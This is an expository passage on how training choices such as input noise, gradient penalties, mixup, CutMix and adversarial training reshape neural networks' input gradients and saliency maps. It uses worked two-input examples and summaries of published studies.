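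Removing layer normalisation is a bigger intervention than folding batch normalisation, because the retrained model has different weights and computes a slightly different function. Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", hidden units that regulate the model's confidence in its prediction, are inactive in the models without layer normalisation. This fits the idea that these neurons worked by changing layer normalisation's divisor. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would miss units that play a part in the original.

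## Input noise and mixup

Input noise and mixup change the training examples, not the layers. They can alter an explanation only through the learned weights, so there is nothing to fold or remove before computing one. Both constrain how the output changes around the training examples, but in different directions, and the difference is clearest in directions that lead away from the data.

### How noise becomes a gradient penalty

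Take a network with one output f(x) that learns by squared error. Each time it sees an example, add independent Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every input feature and keep the label y. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting this into the squared error and keeping terms up to the second order in ε gives

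(f(x + ε) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)(g·ε + ½ εᵀHε) + (g·ε)²

Now average over the noise. Its mean is zero, so g·ε averages to zero. The noise on different features is independent, so (g·ε)² averages to σ²‖g‖², and εᵀHε averages to σ² times the sum of H's diagonal entries, written tr H. The average loss is therefore

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H

The middle term penalises the squared input gradient, the quantity a saliency map displays. The last term contains both the curvature and the error f(x) − y. Bishop, who published this analysis in 1995, argued that this term vanishes near the best fit, because the output there equals the average label for that input, so positive and negative errors cancel.

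A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the approximation holds only while the noise mostly keeps the input within one linear piece. Training with larger noise also penalises differences between neighbouring pieces, which the gradient at x doesn't capture.

For a linear model, the formula is exact. With σ = 0.15, the loss of the two-input model becomes

(w1 − 1)² + 0.0225(w1² + w2²)

which is lowest at w1 = 1/1.0225 ≈ 0.978 and w2 = 0. The useless input loses all its credit, and the only cost is an output of 0.978 instead of 1 for the input (1, 0).

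Getting there is slow, however. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes on average only 0.45% of w2. After 20 steps, w1 has reached 0.969 but w2 is still 0.457, and w2 takes about 870 steps to fall below 0.01. Stopping training when accuracy levels off could therefore leave most of the off-data slope in place. With stronger noise (σ = 0.5), w2 falls below 0.01 in fewer than 80 steps, but w1 also shrinks to 0.8.

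Noise can also change how a model divides credit between useful inputs. Suppose the second input is a copy of the first, so that the examples are (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. Without noise, both weights rise by equal amounts from (0.1, 0.5) until they sum to 1, which gives (0.3, 0.7). The difference between them comes only from the initial weights. With noise of 0.15, the weights end at (0.494, 0.494), because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The Gini index falls from 0.2 to 0, so a sparsity score would be higher for the model trained without noise, although equal weights match the data better.

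### Noise in training and noise in the explanation

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of an input. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, but the network still predicts with the original function.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a steady upward trend with a fine ripple on it. Its slope, 1 + 5 cos(50x), swings between −4 and 6. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 returns almost exactly 1 everywhere, which describes the trend, but the function still has the ripple. Raising x by 0.063 from a crest of the ripple lowers the output by about 0.14, although the smoothed slope predicts a rise.

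A gradient penalty during training penalises the ripple, which raises the average squared slope from 1 to 13.5. Training will therefore flatten the ripple unless fitting the labels requires it. Once the ripple is flattened, the function's plain gradient is close to 1 without smoothing.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that smoothing away background gradients, as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients do, may hide the fact that the model is quite sensitive to background pixels. In their view, a need for smoothing may point to a problem with the model.

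### Penalising the gradient directly

Ross and Doshi-Velez tried to fix the model instead. They revived a method that Drucker and Le Cun had introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation, which adds the squared gradient to the loss explicitly:

H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

Here H(y, ŷ) is the cross-entropy between the label y and the predicted probabilities ŷ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs second derivatives, which slightly more than doubled the time per batch.

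This penalty differs from the one that noise produces because it acts on the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient of the output. With two classes, let z be the logit and p the predicted probability of the correct class. The gradient of the loss is (p − 1) times the gradient of z. When p is 0.99, that multiplier is −0.01, and squaring it makes the penalty on the squared logit gradient 10,000 times smaller. The penalty therefore almost disappears on examples that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

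Similarly, in the two-input model with squared error, a penalty of this kind with λ = 0.1 lowers w2 only from 0.5 to about 0.42, because the gradient of the loss vanishes once the model fits the data.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested a version that replaces the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes, the factor becomes p − ½. At p = 0.99 it is 0.49, which makes the penalty about 2,400 times as strong as the original. This version should remove more of a confident network's off-data slopes, but Ross and Doshi-Velez found that it sometimes destabilised training.

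Their experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on notMNIST, a set of letter images. They chose λ for robustness while keeping at least 97% of the normal validation accuracy. The penalised networks resisted adversarial images made to fool other networks, and generally did better than adversarially trained ones when the disturbances were large. The penalised networks were more vulnerable to images made specifically to fool them.

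Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the penalised networks' input gradients looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but said they could make no quantitative claim about this. When the penalty was too strong, networks tended to have the same gradient for every class's log probability, and a map of such a gradient can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

They did run a pilot study, but its 11 participants judged altered images rather than gradient maps. An attack had changed each image until the network misclassified it as a chosen target digit. Participants did not know the original digit and entered the labels they found most and second most plausible. The study compared an undefended network, one trained with the equal-probability penalty, and one trained by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy of it predicts.

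| Network | MNIST: people chose the target | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: people chose the target | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if a participant listed the target as plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit. The differences between the penalised and undefended networks on this measure had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

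The study provides some evidence about gradients, because the attacks follow them. If following a network's gradient turns a 0 into a convincing 6, the gradient presumably marks the strokes that distinguish the two. But the size of the change could also explain the result. When a network has smaller gradients, it takes a larger change to the image to switch its output, and a larger change is more likely to alter what people see. For example, halving a linear model's gradient doubles the change an attacker needs but leaves the rescaled saliency map the same. A fairer comparison would show people images with equally large changes, or the saliency maps themselves.

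Gradient penalties can also target particular features. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes using them to encourage networks to predict for specific reasons. In the two-input model, a penalty on w2 alone would give weights of exactly (1, 0), without the slight shrinkage of w1 that noise causes. This requires knowing in advance which input is irrelevant, whereas adding noise does not.

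### Does training for interpretable gradients make a network robust?

Earlier work had found that robust networks tend to have clearer gradients. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested the reverse in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, training networks to have clear gradients and then measuring their robustness.

Interpretation regularisation adds two terms to the loss. One pulls the direction of the input gradient towards a target map, and the other keeps the gradient small. The target maps came from an adversarially trained network, because such networks produce maps that look more natural to people.

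An attack changes the prediction only if the gradient turns a small disturbance into a large enough change in output. Shrinking the gradient should therefore help, but the network still needs some gradient to tell the classes apart. If the total gradient is limited, it is best concentrated on features that a small disturbance can't alter. In the two-input model, any gradient with respect to x2 uses up part of that limit without improving accuracy.

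On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness. It also outperformed a penalty that shrinks the gradients of all the outputs regardless of their direction, even though interpretation regularisation acts on only one output's gradient. Using SmoothGrad versions of the target maps improved robustness further, particularly against large perturbations.

The result is hard to interpret because the target maps came from a robust network. A student that matches its teacher's gradients may inherit the teacher's robustness, whether or not people find those gradients interpretable. Noack and colleagues respond that copying alone does not explain the extra gains from SmoothGrad. However, smoothed targets may also teach the student a smoother function, which could itself improve robustness. The study measured robustness, so it does not establish whether the trained networks' maps are more faithful.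 Noack and colleagues do not offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires a network that is already adversarially trained.

### Mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix

In the notation of Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, mixup's blend of two training examples is

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  and  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixup draws the weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is 1, all values are equally likely. When α is small, most values lie near 0 or 1, so one example dominates the blend. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions.

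Manifold mixup does the same to hₖ, the activations of the randomly chosen layer k:

h̃ = λhₖ(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)hₖ(xⱼ)

The remaining layers take h̃ as input, and the label is the same blend as before. If k is the input layer, this is ordinary mixup.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. With a mask m that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, the new image is

x̃ = m ⊙ xᵢ + (1 − m) ⊙ xⱼ

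where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The sides of the rectangle are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a share 1 − λ of the area. If λ = 0.75 and the images are 32 pixels square, CutMix pastes a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the area. The label is again λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ, whatever the rectangle happens to show.

### Which slopes mixing restrains

A Taylor expansion shows what mixup does to the gradient. The first step is to regroup the loss so that each example x keeps its own label y and only its input moves, by a fraction t, towards another training example r. For squared error, this changes the loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the network. It also makes small values of t more likely, so with α = 1 the average t is ⅓ rather than ½. Expanding in t gives

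(f(x + t(r − x)) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + 2t(f(x) − y) g·(r − x) + t²[(g·(r − x))² + (f(x) − y)(r − x)ᵀH(r − x)]

The squared-gradient term for input noise is σ²‖g‖², which penalises slope equally in every direction. For mixup, it is the average of t²(g·(r − x))², which penalises slope only along the lines from x to other training examples r. If the data don't vary in some direction, r − x has no component there, so mixup doesn't penalise slope in that direction, however steep the function is. Mixup's curvature term has the same limitation.

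Mixup encourages the output to follow a straight line from one example's label to the other's, rather than simply flattening the function. In the two-input model, the terms in t and t² push w1 in opposite directions and balance exactly at w1 = 1, so the model keeps its full slope, whereas noise reduced it to 0.978.

Carratino et al. and Zhang et al. published expansions of this kind for mixup. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022) extended the approach to other mixing rules, including CutMix, and to blends of more than two examples. It concludes that every such rule acts as a regulariser on individual pixels and first-layer weights. Because t can be large, these expansions indicate the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

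CutMix restrains slopes differently from mixup because it changes only the pixels inside a rectangle. In the expansion, the product of the slopes at two pixels matters only when the rectangle covers both, which happens often for neighbouring pixels and rarely for distant ones. Mixup changes all pixels together, so the distance between them has no effect. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* draws the same distinction.

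Mixup and CutMix differ in which off-data directions they can reach. Suppose two distant pixels have the same value in every training image. A network could have a slope of 5 at one and −5 at the other, and the two would cancel on every training image. Mixup never exposes these slopes, because blending images in which the pixels match leaves them matching. CutMix can, because the edge of a pasted rectangle can fall between the pixels and give them different values.

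In the DNA encoding, each letter is four numbers that sum to 1. Mixup preserves this sum when it blends two letters, and so does CutMix, provided it pastes whole letters. Input noise changes the sum.

### The two-input example under mixing

In the original two-input example, every blend of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has x2 = 0, so training ends at (1, 0.5), just as it does without mixup. Adding layers and using manifold mixup would not help, because the first layer's weights on x2 would still multiply only zeros.

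CutMix does worse here. Treat the two inputs as an image of two pixels, pair each example with a random one of the two, and always take one pixel from the partner. When the partner is the opposite example, the result is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with a label of 0. The second pixel is blank in both examples, so replacing it changes nothing in the image but halves the label's weight. Replacing the first pixel turns one example into the other and also gives it the label 0. Half of the pairs are opposites, so the average loss is

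½(w1 − 1)² + ½w1²

which is lowest at w1 = 0.5. Since w2 is still 0.5, half of the map now falls on the useless input, up from a third without CutMix.

When the second input is a copy of the first, CutMix does better. Opposite pairs then produce the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with the label 0, and only a model with equal weights can fit these. The table lists the weights after long training.

| Training | Second input always 0 | Second input copies the first |
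|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Input noise, σ = 0.15 | (0.978, 0) | (0.494, 0.494) |
| Mixup | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| CutMix | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Mixup matches plain training in both columns, partly because the model is already linear and so has no nonlinearity for mixup to reduce. In a real network, mixup could change the model's behaviour considerably between examples and still leave its slopes in directions away from the data unchanged. Weight decay would remove those slopes, and many people use it together with mixup.

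CutMix's bad result also exaggerates a real problem. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and shifts the label in proportion to the rectangle's area, even when the rectangle contains only sky or covers only grass and leaves the object intact. The network then learns to assign part of the label to background.

### Does mixup distort what a network learns?

Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), in *FMix*, asked how much a network trained on mixed images still learns about the original ones. They used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short random code and reconstruct it from that code. They trained one on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on mixed ones. They could not directly compute the mutual information between the first autoencoder's codes and those of each of the others, so they estimated a lower bound from reconstructed images and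 an upper bound from real ones, with five training runs for each method.

| Training images | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| Mixup | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| CutMix | 79.5 | 83.2 |

The mixup autoencoder kept less information about the original images than the ordinary one, and the CutMix autoencoder kept more. The ranges don't overlap. Harris and colleagues conclude that mixup, unlike CutMix, distorts the learned function. They think the distortion helps mixup networks generalise by stopping them from learning details specific to single images.

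Autoencoders are trained without labels, though, so the measurement can't detect damage that comes from the labels, as CutMix's did in the two-input example. Harris and colleagues also did not expect the autoencoders' codes to correspond directly to what classifiers learn.

Harris and colleagues also trained five classifiers with each method and computed their Grad-CAM maps. A Grad-CAM map is the sum of a convolutional layer's activation maps, each weighted by how strongly the class score depends on it. The values in a map added up to an average of 146 for ordinary training, 162 for mixup and 131 for CutMix, with standard deviations of 3 to 6. Harris and colleagues take the higher total for mixup as a sign that more features contribute to the network's decisions.

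These regularisers change attribution maps in a consistent way, but total attribution doesn't establish which maps are better, because it doesn't show where the attribution falls. A large total could mean that the network uses the whole object or that it also uses the background.

Harris and colleagues' robustness tests partly fit the Taylor expansion. Mixup helped against random noise and against DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that flips the prediction, but it did not raise worst-case accuracy across the attacks they tried. An attacker who can move an input in any direction can use the slopes that mixup does not constrain, which would explain the worst-case result. This would not explain the gain under random noise, because noise also moves inputs in directions away from the data. They attribute that gain to a resemblance between noisy images and mixup's blends.

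Test accuracy may provide little information about the labels. Harris and colleagues cite experiments by Liang and colleagues in which mixing the labels at random, independently of the images, changed performance only slightly.

### Which features the network uses

A mixing method can also change an explanation by making the network use more of the evidence in an image. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed this for a three-layer convolutional network in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. In their model of the data, each class has two features, such as an aircraft's nose and tail, and either is enough to identify the class. Most images show both features clearly, but a small fraction show mainly one.

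Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, ordinary training learns one feature of each class strongly and the other hardly at all. For example, once a network classifies most images of an animal correctly from the nose, further training does little to teach it the tail. Augmentations that sometimes remove a feature, such as cropping or masking out a square, make the network learn both. CutMix does this too, because its rectangle can cover a feature. Mixup weakens features rather than removing them, and adds features from another image, which they say makes what the network learns more robust to noise.

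Both kinds of network classify ordinary images correctly, and their predictions differ only on the rare images with a single clear feature, but their explanations should differ on almost every image. A faithful map for the network with ordinary training would mark the nose but not the tail, while a faithful map for the other network would mark both. As with the ignored motifs in synthetic DNA, a score based on the whole aircraft would probably be higher for the second map, although both are faithful.

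CutMix networks had the smallest Grad-CAM totals, although the theory that they use more features might suggest larger ones. The two results may still be compatible, since a network could use several small features instead of one large region. The proof also assumes that features are equally important and never overlap, which is seldom true of real objects.

*Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) compared networks trained with different augmentations by how well they align with human judgement, how faithful their explanations are to the model, and how many human-recognisable concepts they contain. Networks trained on mixed images were less interpretable, especially those trained with CutMix or with SaliencyMix, a variant that pastes a visually prominent patch.

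That ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in *FMix*, where CutMix preserved the most information about the images. The two studies measured different things, and the interpretability study is more relevant here because it tested explanations of classifiers. CutMix can keep the content of images intact and still teach a classifier to rely on fragments, or on background that came with part of a label. Explanations of such a classifier could be accurate and still align poorly with human judgement, since a person looks for the whole object. The faithfulness measure is therefore a better guide to whether the explanations themselves got worse.

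## Why adversarial training changes input gradients

Adversarial training perturbs each training example in the way that raises the loss most, rather than at random as input noise does. The slopes it removes depend on how we measure the size of a perturbation.

### The objective and the attack

Let θ stand for the network's weights and δ for a change to an input x with label y. Adversarial training solves

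min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The inner maximisation finds the attack, the outer minimisation trains the network, and ε limits the size of the perturbation δ, commonly measured by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so the attacker can change every pixel at once by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change.

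No formula gives the worst δ for a deep network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a fast approximation that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. They argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too linearly, so many tiny input changes add up. Training on such examples also acted as a regulariser, lowering a network's test error on MNIST.

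Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes several smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(xₜ), y))]

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 0.03 and an α of 0.02, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can move to 0.52 on the first step and 0.54 on the second, which Π reduces to 0.53. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the final image. With an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and Π shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computation.

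### From a budget to a gradient penalty

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g = L(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which adds ε|gᵢ| for every feature. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best choice is to point δ along g, which adds ε times the length of g. The attacked losses are therefore

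ℓ∞ budget: L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, with ‖g‖₁ = Σ|gᵢ|

ℓ2 budget: L(x) + ε‖g‖₂, with ‖g‖₂ = √(Σgᵢ²)

The same argument works for any norm. The penalty is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of δ·g when δ has norm at most 1.

Compare the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4). Both have length 5, so the ℓ2 penalty is 5ε for each. The ℓ1 penalty is 5ε for the first and 7ε for the second. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favours a gradient that concentrates on few features, and an ℓ2 budget has no such preference. (The penalty from input noise, which uses the squared length, has none either.)

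Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, bound the error of this approximation. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the error under an ℓ2 budget of ε is at most λε²/2. The bound is much weaker for the ℓ∞ attacks that people use in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each of them by 8/255, a common budget, moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Squaring 1.74 instead of 8/255 makes the bound about 3,000 times as large. In a ReLU network, the gradient also jumps wherever a unit switches on, so no finite λ holds exactly.

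The gradient g also differs from a saliency map, which shows the gradient of an output rather than of the loss. With two classes, g is a multiple of the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so both give the same picture after rescaling. With more classes, g combines the gradients of all the logits, and a sparse g doesn't guarantee a sparse map for any single logit.

Gong and colleagues also use the duality in reverse, choosing a penalty and then deriving the attack that produces it. If the attacker has a separate ℓ2 limit on each patch of the image, the penalty is the sum of the gradient's lengths over the patches, which favours gradients concentrated in a few whole patches over gradients scattered across pixels. If the attack's objective subtracts nothing for small changes and a quadratic term for larger ones, the penalty combines the ℓ1 norm with the squared ℓ2 norm. They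 expected this to give more stable maps than the ℓ1 norm alone.

### The two-input example under attack

For the linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 with squared error, the inner maximum has an exact solution. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the output by at most ε(|w1| + |w2|) and pushes it away from the label. For both training examples, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, the loss becomes

(|w1 − 1| + ε|w1| + ε|w2|)²

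Any weight on x2 adds to this, so the best w2 is 0. If ε is below 1, raising w1 towards 1 lowers the first term faster than it raises the second, so the best w1 is 1. With weights of (1, 0), the useless input loses all its credit, and w1 doesn't shrink as it did under noise.

An ℓ2 budget replaces |w1| + |w2| with √(w1² + w2²) and has the same minimum, but training approaches it more slowly. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the gradient with respect to w2 stays almost as large when w2 is small. With ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, w2 reaches zero in fewer than 200 steps. Under the ℓ2 budget, the gradient shrinks in proportion to w2, so w2 takes well over 1,000 steps to fall below 0.01.

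The first-order penalty fades once the model fits the data, as Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty did, so it would not give (1, 0) on its own. The term ε²(|w1| + |w2|)², which the first-order approximation drops, removes w2. A real attack therefore has a larger effect than the approximation predicts on examples that the network already fits.

### Maps that resemble the image

One theory of why robust networks have clearer maps does not involve sparsity. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from the observation that structures in the photograph reappear in a robust network's saliency map. They measured the resemblance by an alignment score,

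α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

which for images of equal brightness is highest when the map is proportional to the image itself. They measured robustness by the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. For a linear classifier that takes the sign of w·x, this distance is |w·x|/‖w‖₂. The gradient is w, so robustness and alignment are the same number.

In the two-input example, the input (1, 0) has an alignment of 0.89 under plain training, where the gradient is (1, 0.5). The alignment is 1 after adversarial training and 0.20 in the batch-normalised model, where the gradient is (1, 5). Each alignment also equals the distance from the input to that model's decision boundary.

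The identity extends to some deep networks. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the input doubles every output, so each output equals x·∇f(x), as in a linear model. In a linear approximation around x, the distance to the boundary again equals the alignment, now computed from the difference between the top two class scores. Biases add a constant to that difference, which makes the distance and the alignment less closely related. Batch normalisation also contributes to this constant through its stored means.

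Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with the squared gradient penalty, not with adversarial examples. They varied the penalty's strength to get networks of different robustness, training 16 for MNIST and fine-tuning a series of ResNet50s for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the constants from the biases began to dominate the scores.

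Within a single network, the two quantities were highly correlated across MNIST images but not visibly correlated across ImageNet images. So the theory describes average differences between ImageNet networks but doesn't explain why a particular photograph's map is clear. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more linear, which brought them closer to the case where the identity holds.

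Alignment is a doubtful measure of explanation quality. A map that copied the image would score best, whatever the network was using. The score also depends on how the image is encoded, since a pixel with value 0 adds nothing to x·∇f(x) even if that 0 is evidence for the class. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability for this reason.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks make gradients sparse

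Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied models with a single layer, where the ℓ1 norm appears without any approximation. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is g(−y w·x) for some increasing function g, as in logistic regression. The worst change to feature i is then −y·sign(wᵢ)·ε, and the loss under attack is exactly

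g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)

They define the strength of a feature as the average of y·xᵢ, the label times the feature's value, after shifting the feature so that its two class averages are equal and opposite. Their theorem describes the average training step for a group of features that are independent of the others given the label. If the group's weighted average strength is below the attack budget ε, its weights shrink on average, faster the further the strength falls short. If all the group's weights are zero, they grow in the direction that matches the label. A feature that shifts by only 0.05 between the classes therefore loses its weight under a budget of 0.1, because the attacker can more than reverse its signal. In a one-layer model, integrated gradients are proportional to the weights times the change from the baseline, so a model with sparse weights also has sparse attribution maps.

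A second theorem connects attacks with stability. For the same models and convex g, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the integrated gradients of the loss between x and a nearby input. This holds because those attributions sum to the change in loss, and under the worst attack they are all positive. However, an explanation is usually called stable when the maps for x and its neighbour are similar. Chalasani and colleagues treat the penalised quantity as similar to the difference between those maps on intuitive grounds, without proof.

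An ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights takes less computation than adversarial training and, for logistic regression, makes attribution maps nearly as sparse. In convolutional networks, however, Chalasani and colleagues found that the maps were much less sparse with the ℓ1 penalty than with adversarial training at similar accuracy. Sparse weights are not the same as sparse input gradients in a network with hidden layers, and a theorem about one-layer models can't explain why those gradients are sparse.

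Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, supply a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their objective has three terms:

average loss + ε × (average slope under attack) + λ × (half the sum of squared weights)

For each example, the middle term is the furthest an attack within the budget can move the output towards the wrong class, divided by ε. As ε approaches zero, this becomes the dual norm of the output's gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Because the term uses the gradient of the output rather than the loss, it doesn't shrink as the network fits its data.

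Lunk and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink. They prove that some subsequence of the best networks then converges to an optimal classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α × (complexity of f)

The complexity of f is half the smallest sum of squared weights that lets an infinitely wide network represent f, and α is the limit of λ/ε. For a linear model, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. Statisticians have long used penalties of this type to get sparse weights.

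The theorem assumes that the budget ε shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that ε√m grows without limit and ε√n grows faster than (log n)^1.5. Weight decay λ must shrink at the same rate as the budget, so that α is neither zero nor infinite. One valid choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. In practice, people fix the budget in advance and set weight decay separately. The theorem also uses a variant of the adversarial training objective that matches the ordinary one only for certain losses, which don't include cross-entropy, the usual choice.

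The theorem selects among optimal classifiers, but cross-entropy has only one. Its best output at any point is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, which the data determine completely. The theorem therefore has no effect in the limit, and any sparsity must come from the budget being larger than zero. Absolute error, |f(x) − y|, allows several optimal classifiers, because any output between 0 and 1 is equally good wherever the classes are equally likely.

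Lunk and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on an artificial dataset. They drew points from a square and assigned labels at random within a smaller square at its centre. Ordinary training produced a highly irregular decision boundary in the smaller square, and adversarial training produced a simpler one. With ℓ∞ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient there involved only one input. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

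They then tested the prediction on deeper networks, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and pretrained ResNet50s on ImageNet. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, the ℓ1 norm of the gradients fell and more of their entries lay below a fixed threshold. Neither result establishes sparsity, since halving every entry would produce both. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient with d entries, it is

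(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

which is 0 when all entries have the same size, 1 when only one is non-zero, and unaffected by rescaling. It also rose with the budget on both datasets. Few entries were exactly zero, so "sparse" here means that most entries were very small compared with the largest.

The comparisons with other regularisers are the strongest evidence for the role of the attack norm. On CIFAR-10, increasing weight decay barely changed Hoyer sparsity. Training against ℓ2 attacks changed accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, but it did not raise Hoyer sparsity, which fell as the attack budget grew. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 with or without weight decay, 0.20 with ℓ∞ adversarial training and 0.22 with the theorem's objective. These experiments go well beyond the theorem's conditions, but the difference between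 ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks matches the dual-norm derivation.

### Robustness in off-data directions

Sparsity can't fully explain why robust gradients look meaningful, because networks trained against ℓ2 attacks also have gradients that people find clearer. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes another explanation. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. From any photograph, a few directions in that space lead to other plausible photographs, and the rest lead to something like static. The paper argues that robust training mainly removes the slopes in the directions that lead to static, so what remains of the gradient looks like a plausible change to the image.

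Their argument splits the gradient into a part g_on along the data and a part g_off perpendicular to it. Because the two are at right angles, a squared-gradient penalty splits as well:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

Reducing g_on lowers accuracy, since the network needs some slope along the data to tell the classes apart, but reducing g_off does not lower accuracy on the training data. So even a penalty that weights all directions equally should remove the off-data slopes first. In a linear model with squared error and weight decay, the off-data component of the final weights is exactly zero. That is why w2 disappears from the two-input example under noise and either kind of attack.

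Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the fraction of the squared gradient lying off the data equals the fraction of the network's response to small random noise that comes from off-data noise. This is close to a restatement, because a small disturbance changes the output by its product with the gradient. Their more substantive claim is that robust training lowers this fraction in deep networks. They support it with experiments but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

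One experiment used ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods, each at many strengths, and an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the data. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the data than to noise along it. As regularisation increased, sensitivity off the data fell while sensitivity along the data stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the data also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

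Srinivas and colleagues judged how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more realistic. The similarity was highest at intermediate regularisation strengths, where the networks were accurate and insensitive to off-data noise, and fell when regularisation was excessive. This comparison is indirect because it uses a generator as a stand-in for the ideal classifier and another network to measure the similarity.

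Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the off-data part of the gradient more directly. They generated digits from a model with 10 adjustable factors, so each 1,024-pixel image had exactly 10 directions along the data. Projecting a gradient onto those directions and dividing by its full length gives a score between 0 and 1, and a random vector scores about 0.1. The average was 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so more than half of the robust network's squared gradient length still lay off the data. They also found that good generalisation alone doesn't align gradients with the data, and that under ordinary training the alignment got worse as the network fitted its labels more closely.

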